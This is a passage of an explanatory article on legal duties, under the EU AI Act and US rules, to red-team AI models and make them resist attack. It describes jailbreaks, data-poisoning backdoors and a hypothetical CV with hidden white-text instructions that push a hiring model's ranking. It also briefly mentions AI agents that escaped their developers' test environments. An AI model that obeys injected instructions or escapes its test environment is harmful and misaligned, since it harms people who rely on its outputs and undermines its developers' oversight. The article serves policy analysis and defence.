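# Legal duties on AI developers to resist attack and to red-team their models

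## Adversarial attacks, red-teaming and three kinds of legal duty

People can manipulate AI models into misbehaving. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and several US states have responded by imposing legal duties on developers, the companies that build a model or system and put it on the market (EU law calls them "providers"). One kind of duty concerns how well a system withstands manipulation. A second requires the developer to attack its own model before outsiders do, and a third requires it to publish an account of how it limits severe risks and then follow it. No developer can rule out a successful attack, so each of these laws has to require less than complete protection. A court that later hears a claim for damages must then decide how much weight to give the developer's compliance.

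Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes it from robustness against accidents. For example, a diagnostic model may get worse at reading X-rays if a hospital buys a new machine that produces images in a slightly different format. An adversary looks for the inputs on which the model does worst, so the model's average performance is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

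### How people attack a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It sorts the known attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can access. Four of these attacks matter most here.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it. The best-known cases are images. Altering a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, can change the label a model assigns, and researchers have made vision systems classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

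A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards here are any measures against harmful use, including refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. Jailbreaks work partly because a model's general training covers far more ground than its safety training, so the model can carry out some harmful requests that are unlike anything it learned to refuse. They also work partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and a clever user can use that training to get around the refusals. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many kinds of harmful request.

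In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model processes. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they read as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to a decades-old flaw in database software. In the indirect form, a third party plants the text in a web page or an email, and the victim is often the person who asked the model to read it. The attack is more dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning software that can take actions such as sending messages or running code, because the planted text can trigger those actions.

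Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, and an attacker who controls even a small part of that text may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave in a way the attacker chose when a particular word or phrase appears. The model can behave normally until then. Researchers have found backdoors that survived later safety training.

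The attacker's access matters as much as the technique. Most people can only send queries to a model on the developer's servers. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can retrain a copy to remove the refusals and run it without the developer's filters. Jailbreaks that attackers develop on an open model also sometimes work on a closed one.

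### Why a fixed test cannot settle the matter

Suppose a developer collects 3,000 known attacks and the model resists every one. Ordinary statistics would then put the true success rate of attacks below roughly one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, if future attacks came from the same pool as the tested ones. They won't, because attackers choose their methods after the developer has chosen its defences, and they look for attacks the developer did not test.

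Even a true attack success rate of one in a thousand leaves a substantial risk, because attackers can automate their attempts. If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares how defences against prompt injection perform against fixed attack templates, written without seeing the defence, and adaptive attacks, which change in response to each result. Some of the defences that looked strongest against the templates let the adaptive attacks through up to half the time.

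A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is robust either. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence against prompt injection, tested its own system with an automated attacker that made no progress, but does not report this as a success. The attacker learns from differences between better and worse attempts, and here it received no signal to learn from, so its failure might reflect only its own limits. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", which also applies to much commercial testing.

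Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore cannot rule out such a prompt. But the result does not show that anyone could find the prompt with reasonable effort, so Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release. Testing can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than most would-be attackers will put in. The case for a legal duty to test rests on this limited benefit. Vassilev and colleagues add that organisations may need measures beyond testing, such as designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail.

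### A red-team exercise from start to finish

In red-teaming, or adversarial testing, people or programs attack a model to find its failures before others do. Testers first decide who the imagined attacker is and what they want. A novice seeking help with a biological weapon calls for different tests from a fraudster seeking customer records. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, for which attacks unrelated to banking produce a misleading score.

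Next the developer decides what access to give testers. They may get only the public interface, as any member of the public would. Or they may get the model's weights, a version without its filters, or documents on how the safeguards work. With more access, testers can usually find more weaknesses in the same number of days, which matters because a real attacker may have months. The developer can use its own staff, outsiders or both.

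Some testers attack a model by hand, in long conversations that start out harmless. Others run a search program that varies an input and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. A common automated set-up uses three models. An attacker model writes an attempt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker then uses the score to write its next attempt.

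The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. If 30 out of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this figure comes from one session and may change in the next, so testers should repeat the run and look at the spread. The judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded also makes mistakes, passing some harmful answers and flagging some harmless ones. The rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose to count, so two developers can both report 3% after measuring quite different things.

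For these reasons, some testers instead measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, timed its experts as they looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that finding one took about 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the extra time applied only to certain models and kinds of request.

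The developer then fixes the flaws that the testers report. It may retrain the model on the successful attacks, adjust a filter, or restrict a feature or a group of accounts. A fix can easily be too narrow, blocking the wording that the testers used but not close variants of it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* identifies this as a recurring weakness of training on attacks, which leaves the defence brittle where the training examples omit whole strategies.

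The last step is to retest. The testers rerun the old attacks, and they should also try to break the repair itself. Vassilev and colleagues observe that trying to break a repair is difficult and slow, which weakens evaluations of new defences, and that many defences look powerful until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating the whole exercise whenever the system changes substantially.

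In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and that the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models.

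That evidence is useful because it ranks the models and suggests that a casual attacker using methods like FAR.AI's would probably give up on the best two. It doesn't show that no jailbreak exists, or that someone with a better idea would have to spend $14,000 to find one. Vassilev and colleagues say more generally that tests may miss what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can find, and that a result describes a model at one moment. A new attack can make the result out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

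### Outcome, process and disclosure duties

Legislators have responded with three kinds of duty. An outcome duty requires the developer to reach a level of resistance. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk AI systems, which are strictly regulated because they are used in areas such as hiring or medical devices. A process duty requires the developer to carry out certain tests, as Article 55 of the same Act does for the most capable general-purpose models. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish what it does and keep to it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks.

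A developer can break one of these duties while meeting the others. It might test carefully but still sell a system that falls below the required level of robustness, or skip the tests but have a robust model. If a company's framework promises two rounds of outside testing and the company runs only one, it breaks its disclosure duty even if nobody ever jailbreaks the model. A company that promised very little may have done everything it promised.

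The technical problem affects outcome duties most directly, because nobody can guarantee complete resistance to attack and resistance involves trade-offs. Vassilev and colleagues note that a system optimised for adversarial robustness may become less accurate. What an outcome duty requires therefore depends heavily on how a word like "appropriate" is interpreted.

In claims for damages, negligence makes a person liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes them liable for certain harms no matter how careful they were.

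### The US executive order of 2023

The US government defined AI red-teaming in a legal instrument before any of these statutes existed. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was broader than the usual meaning in security, where a red team imitates an attacker. Under the order's wording, a structured check for discriminatory answers could count as red-teaming even if it involved no attack.

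The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to make certain developers report their results to the federal government. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had conducted on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication, along with the measures they had taken in response. Read literally, this interim rule did not require a company that had done no red-teaming to report any red-teaming results. In the terms above, the requirement was closest to a disclosure duty, since developers had to report only to the government and the order set no minimum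 standard for the results.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 entries. The glossary that Vassilev and colleagues published for NIST two months later describes red-teaming in nearly the same words as the order did. The state laws also use the order's figure of 10^26 operations in their definition of a frontier model.

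The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers. The binding American duties on frontier developers have come from the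 states, beginning with California, whose governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

### The jailbreak example

A hypothetical case helps compare these laws. A large developer tests a new model for three weeks before release. Outside testers find two jailbreaks, and the developer repairs both. Four months after release, a stranger publishes a third, and a user does serious harm with it.

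## EU AI Act, Article 15: high-risk systems must resist attack

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, to cope with errors and to resist attack. This is a duty to achieve an outcome, but the Act does not quantify how much resistance it requires. The required level depends on the meaning of "appropriate", on two neighbouring articles about risk, and on technical standards that the European standards bodies have not finished.

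A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Some medical devices fall into this group. A system can also be high-risk because Annex III to the Act lists its use, in areas such as education, credit, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

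A general chatbot model is not high-risk merely because people can misuse it. The developer in the jailbreak example has no duties under Article 15 for the model alone, although Article 55 may apply. If another company builds a hiring tool on that model, that company is the provider of a high-risk system. It is responsible for the whole tool, including the model, which it did not train and may be unable to inspect.

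### What the article requires

Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". A researcher might measure consistency as the variance of a robustness score over time, but some variation is unavoidable and the Act doesn't say how much is acceptable. Consistency is especially awkward to require for resistance to attack, since a new jailbreak can suddenly lower it. The lifecycle requirement probably means that developers have to plan for repairs after the sale.

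Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. It does not name cybersecurity, but it mentions "any other relevant performance metrics". Paragraph 3 requires the developer to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested.

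Paragraph 4 deals with accidents. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly when people or other systems interact with it. The developer must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup systems. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that its biased outputs influence what it learns later. For example, a hiring system that learns from its own past recommendations can reinforce an early bias.

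Paragraph 5 deals with attacks. High-risk systems must be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit a vulnerability to change what the system is used for, what it produces or how well it works. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five things:

- data poisoning
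- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model
- "model flaws"

The list does not name jailbreaks or prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues found no established technical meaning for "model flaws", the only item on the list that is not a kind of attack. They suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. To test whether a weakness is specific to AI, they propose imagining the same system with hand-written rules in place of the model and checking whether the weakness disappears.

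Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 and several other EU security laws also require organisational measures. The omission is odd because much of the work of resisting attack is organisational, such as watching for new jailbreaks and deciding what to do about them.

As Nolte and colleagues show, the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidents and puts deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Machine learning readers who look for adversarial robustness under "robustness" may therefore miss the relevant rule. EU ethics guidelines from 2019 treated resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act. The split fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cyber threats to include accidental causes as well as deliberate ones. This matters for developers who hope to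 rely on a certificate under that older law.

### How much resistance is enough

Articles 8 and 9 largely determine what "appropriate" means in Article 15. Article 8(1), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 8* page, measures compliance against the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires the developer to identify risks as part of a risk management system. Under Article 9(5), which activeMind.legal reproduces, the developer must then eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

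"Generally acknowledged" suggests techniques that the field has accepted. A defence that competent developers commonly use would qualify, even if a particular company found it expensive, but one that a single laboratory published last month probably would not.

Defences against prompt injection show why developers must do more than match the state of the art. Adaptive attacks defeat some of the defences that look strongest, so a developer could install the best accepted defence and still have a system that fails constantly. The remaining risk must also be acceptable. If the best available defence leaves too much risk, the developer has to narrow what the system does, have a person review its output before a decision is made, or keep it off the market. The developer first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and a supervisory authority can later disagree.

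The Act does not expect systems to resist every attack. Nolte and colleagues read the phrase about relevant circumstances as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot do so. They also argue that the Act sets a "(slightly) lower standard" for attacks than for errors, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because errors are mostly within the developer's control, while attacks by outsiders are less so.

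The wording only weakly supports this reading. "As resilient as possible" is demanding, but it also limits the duty to what is possible. "Shall be resilient" has no such limit until the next sentence of the Article, which refers to the circumstances and the risks. A court could reasonably treat "resilient" alone as equally strict.

A bigger problem with the argument from control is that paragraph 4 expressly covers errors that come from a system's surroundings and from the people who use it. A developer doesn't control the hospital that buys a new X-ray machine or the clerk who types a date into the wrong field, any more than it controls attackers. In all these cases, the developer does control the design. Having less control reduces what is possible, which "as resilient as possible" already allows for, but it doesn't explain why a developer should do less than it can.

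Cost is a better argument for a lower standard. Attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defences, so a developer could go on spending on security indefinitely. Heavy defences can also make a system less accurate, and Article 9(4) allows for the need to balance the Act's requirements against one another. On that view, the standard for resisting attacks is proportionate to the threat. It could be modest for a system that hardly anyone has a reason to attack, and close to the standard for errors where attacks are cheap, predictable and profitable. However, the duty in Article 9(5) to reduce risks as far as feasible applies whatever their cause, which leaves little room for a lower standard once the developer has identified an attack as a risk.

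### Whole systems and single models

Article 15 sets requirements for AI systems, while most research on adversarial robustness measures models. Besides the model, a system includes its user interface, databases, filters and the software that prepares inputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the list in paragraph 5 that a developer must assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system.

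The strength of combined defenses is hard to calculate from separate tests. Suppose that hidden instructions sway a ranking model in 20% of attempts, and that a filter catches 90% of the documents containing them. If the two failures were independent, 2% of attempts would succeed. But the 90% figure came from ordinary attacks, and it no longer applies when an attacker knows about the filter and writes instructions to get past it. A developer that reports the 2% without attacking the combined system hasn't tested how well it resists such an attacker.

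Researchers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on clean inputs with its accuracy on altered ones. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than another. In a hiring system that ranks 200 applicants, for instance, moving one applicant from 140th place to 3rd barely changes the average error, but a metric calculated only on the shortlist would clearly show the change.

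Companies that build on someone else's model depend on that supplier for much of this information. Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information, technical access and other help that the high-risk provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the article in July 2026. When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of use may be enough, so cautious suppliers have reason to include one.

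### Hidden text in a CV

Suppose an employer uses a language-model system to rank 200 job applicants. One applicant adds a sentence to her CV telling the system to rate her as the strongest candidate, in white text on a white background so that recruiters won't see it. The software extracts all the text in the file, the model follows the hidden instruction, and she moves from 140th place to 3rd.

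This is an indirect prompt injection. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, and their draft standard on the subject, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists documents as one possible source of such attacks. The ranking is an output, and the applicant altered it by exploiting a vulnerability. It is doubtful whether she is an "unauthorised third party".

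The applicant is a third party in the ordinary sense, since she neither made the system nor uses it. The paragraph may not cover her if "unauthorised" describes the person, because the employer invited her to upload a document. It does cover her if the word describes the act, because nobody gave applicants permission to instruct the ranking software.

It is better to interpret paragraph 5 according to what a person does. The paragraph expressly covers inputs designed to make a model err, and these will often come from people who may lawfully supply inputs, so excluding those people would leave out many of the attacks it names.

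One counter-argument is that Recital 76, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, refers to "malicious third parties", and an applicant who wants a job is not obviously malicious. But recitals are not strictly binding, and the applicants she pushes down the ranking lose out whatever her motive.

Suppose instead that a recruitment agency had accidentally left the hidden sentence in a template. Paragraph 4, which deals with errors, would then apply. The file, the weakness and the effect on the ranking could all be identical, and the developer would fix the weakness the same way. It would be strange if the developer owed less protection because the applicant acted on purpose.

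Some applicants hide keywords instead of an instruction. Hidden keywords would also fool an old-fashioned program that counts matching words, so the weakness is not specific to AI under the replacement test that Nolte and colleagues propose. It is still a system vulnerability, and the general duty of resilience in paragraph 5 covers it.

One applicant's successful attack doesn't prove that the developer broke the law, because the Act permits some residual risk. The developer would have to show that it took the risk seriously and achieved an acceptable level of resistance. It could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, since strangers with a strong motive to manipulate the system write every input it reads.

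Its defences might follow the five verbs in paragraph 5. To prevent the attack, the software could read only the text a person would see on the page. To detect it, the software could compare the visible text with the extracted text and flag any difference. To respond, the system could hold a flagged CV for a recruiter, and to resolve the problem, the employer could rank the affected applicants again. To control the damage, the developer could prevent the system from rejecting anyone without a recruiter's decision.

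The developer would also need records of tests in which the attackers knew about these defences. White text is an old trick that is easy to block, so a developer that failed to block it would have a poor case. The developer would have a much stronger case if an applicant swayed the model with some new wording in plain view.

An authorised user who jailbreaks the system is harder to fit into the paragraph. For example, a recruiter with a valid login might use a jailbreak to make the hiring tool sort candidates by age, which its safeguards should prevent. The recruiter works for the employer, which bought the system and uses it under its own authority, so in ordinary language the recruiter is neither unauthorised nor a third party. Paragraph 4 does not obviously cover this case, because it is about errors and the recruiter acted deliberately.

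Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but they do not examine this wording. One could argue that a login authorises only some uses, so a recruiter who goes beyond them becomes unauthorised. But that would not explain why the recruiter counts as a "third party". The draft standard defines direct prompt injection as an attack through crafted input that runs contrary to the system's intended use, whoever the attacker is.

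In any case, a developer would be unwise to rely on the gap, because Article 9 requires it to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, and an employee trying to get round a refusal is highly foreseeable.

The legislators addressed circumvention more plainly in 2026. The Omnibus added a ban, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that its developer never intended for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable circumvention into account.

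This rule covers jailbreaks by any user, authorised or not, and applies to AI systems generally, including those that are not high-risk. "Reliably" is stronger than "appropriate", but neither word sets a numerical threshold.

### How a developer shows that it complies

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the developer compiles the technical documentation, checks its own system and signs a declaration. Only the biometric systems on that list can require a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. A hiring system can therefore go on sale without any outsider having tried to attack it.

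A manufacturer of a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in the law governing that product, with the Article 15 requirements added. If that law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they have applied harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

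A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and whose reference the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it satisfies the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow them has to argue from the text of Article 15 alone that its system complies.

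The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and in October 2025 they decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public consultation on a draft goes well, they may skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A year later they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including those on robustness and cybersecurity.

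The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most relevant to attacks. Its public consultation closes on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice of the draft from the German standards institute, DIN. The companion draft on risk management came later, and its German consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Much of prEN 18282 concerns process. The developer identifies the system's circumstances, weaknesses and threats, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. According to CEN-CENELEC, one of its principles is that "It is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks". Another lets a developer use an alternative to a technique that is not reasonably attainable, provided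 it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. If the final version keeps this approach, a developer will mostly show that it met a duty to achieve an outcome by showing that it followed a process.

That is a sensible way to handle a property that nobody can measure conclusively, but a standard can fall behind new attacks. Attackers keep learning after a standard is finished, and comments on an accelerated standard have to wait for its next edition. A system could keep its presumption of conformity while a widely known new attack defeats it. An authority could then try to rebut the presumption, and Article 8 would help because it ties compliance to the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues point out more generally that standards can struggle to keep pace with the technology.

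Under Article 42, a system with a certificate or statement of conformity issued under the Cybersecurity Act is also presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate or statement covers them. In the Omnibus, the European Union added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital components. High-risk systems that meet its conditions count as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The recitals limit this to the requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates therefore shouldn't establish that a ranking model resists manipulation through hidden text.

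### Fines and postponed dates

A developer that breaches Article 15 faces a fine under Article 99(4) of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended that rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million.

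When setting the fine, the authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. Good testing can therefore help a developer even when its system falls short. Authorities can also order repairs or take a system off the market. Separate rules determine how a breach affects a claim for damages.

National authorities do most of the supervising. The main exception is a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. The Commission's AI Office usually has sole authority over these systems, although regulated products and some listed uses stay with national authorities. A developer that sold a hiring tool built on its own model would therefore answer to the AI Office. If it ignored an order to fix the tool, the AI Office could add periodic penalties of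 up to 5% of the developer's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU has only gained time. That criticism is largely fair for Article 15, because the Omnibus, the law that moved the dates, left the article's wording unchanged. But enforcing the article in August 2026 would have meant fining companies under a standard that nobody had yet defined.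 The delay is useful if the standards arrive before the new dates.

Some regulated products may end up with different rules. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products. The Omnibus has also removed machinery from the direct scope of these articles. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

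Systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit is sold before the rules begin to apply, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A hiring system sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 15.

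The exemption may also discourage major security improvements. A small patch against a new attack would presumably not count as a significant change, but rebuilding the system to make it much harder to attack might, and the developer would then have to meet all the requirements.

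## EU AI Act, Article 55: adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to attack their own models, document the results and reduce the risks they find. It applies to the model itself, regardless of what other companies later build on it. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, more than a year before Article 15 begins to apply. The first enforcement dispute is about AI agents that escaped their developers' test environments. Its outcome depends largely on whether the duties apply before a developer releases a model.

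### Which models count

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

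Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Raising the parameters to 120 billion would bring the total to about 1.08 × 10^25, above the threshold. The US state laws set their threshold ten times higher.

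Nolte and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether computation reflects risk. The Act allows for error in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria for designation include the model's performance on benchmarks and its number of business users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept that.

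The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Developers plan how much computation they will use before training starts, so this duty can arise months before release.

Article 55 also applies to models whose weights anyone can download. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk. The Act has no specific rule for users training the refusals out of a model they have downloaded.

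### The four duties

Paragraph 1, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, adds four duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models:

- (a) The developer must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must conduct and document adversarial testing in order to find and reduce systemic risks.
- (b) It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
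- (c) It must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also cover possible corrective measures.
- (d) It must ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of these duties sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. In duty (a), "state of the art" describes the developer's methods, not the model's score. A developer that runs excellent tests and documents them fully could meet duty (a) even if half the attacks succeed.

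The word "standardised" can sensibly be read as applying to the conditions of the test, such as how many days the testers get, what access they have and whether they may change their approach after each failure. A fixed list of attacks would show little about how well a model resists attackers who adapt.

Duty (b) requires a developer to mitigate the risks it has found, not just record them, but doesn't specify how far it must reduce them. Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 9's requirements that risks be reduced as far as feasible and that the remaining risk be acceptable. On a literal reading, a developer that cut the success rate of an attack from 50% to 40% would have mitigated the risk. The Commission would surely reject such a token effort, but it would have to argue from the purpose of the duty or from an outside benchmark such as the EU Code of Practice, which sets out what the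 tests should consist of.

Duty (d), on cybersecurity, comes closest to requiring a particular outcome. Recital 115 includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity protection should take into account. Nolte and colleagues equate that phrase with jailbreaking and conclude that cybersecurity in Article 55 includes adversarial robustness.

That reading is plausible, but the rest of the recital makes it less certain. The protective measures it suggests include securing model weights, servers and data sets, and controlling physical and digital access. These measures guard against theft and intrusion but do little to stop a customer from jailbreaking the model with a prompt. A developer could argue that the safety measures in question are only those that guard against theft and intrusion, and that duties (a) and (b) deal with jailbreaks. This may matter little in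 practice for jailbreaks that create a systemic risk, because duties (a) and (b) cover those anyway. But no part of Article 55 clearly applies to a jailbreak that creates only minor risks.

### "Adequate" and "appropriate"

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 15 requires an "appropriate" one. Nolte and colleagues consider whether the difference matters. In ordinary English, "adequate" suggests an acceptable minimum, and "appropriate" suggests the right level for the situation, which may be higher. A lower standard for general-purpose models would make some sense because their developers can't foresee every use, whereas the developer of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for and who might want to cheat it.

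They also give two reasons to treat the words as synonyms. Recital 115 uses both in one sentence. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions also each use a single word in both articles. The second reason is strong, because all language versions of an EU law have equal authority and a court will be reluctant to find a distinction that exists only in some of them. What the word requires can still differ between a hiring tool and a general chatbot, because their risks differ.

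Nolte and colleagues also note that Article 55, unlike Article 15, contains no explicit duty of robustness against errors and accidents. They suggest the reason may be political, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models and legislators added the rules during difficult negotiations. If a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system, both sets of requirements apply.

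Duty (b) covers systemic risks whatever their cause, and Recital 110 mentions unintended problems of control alongside deliberate misuse. A developer must therefore deal with an accidental failure that could cause large-scale harm, although it has no general duty to keep its model's answers consistent.

### How a developer demonstrates compliance

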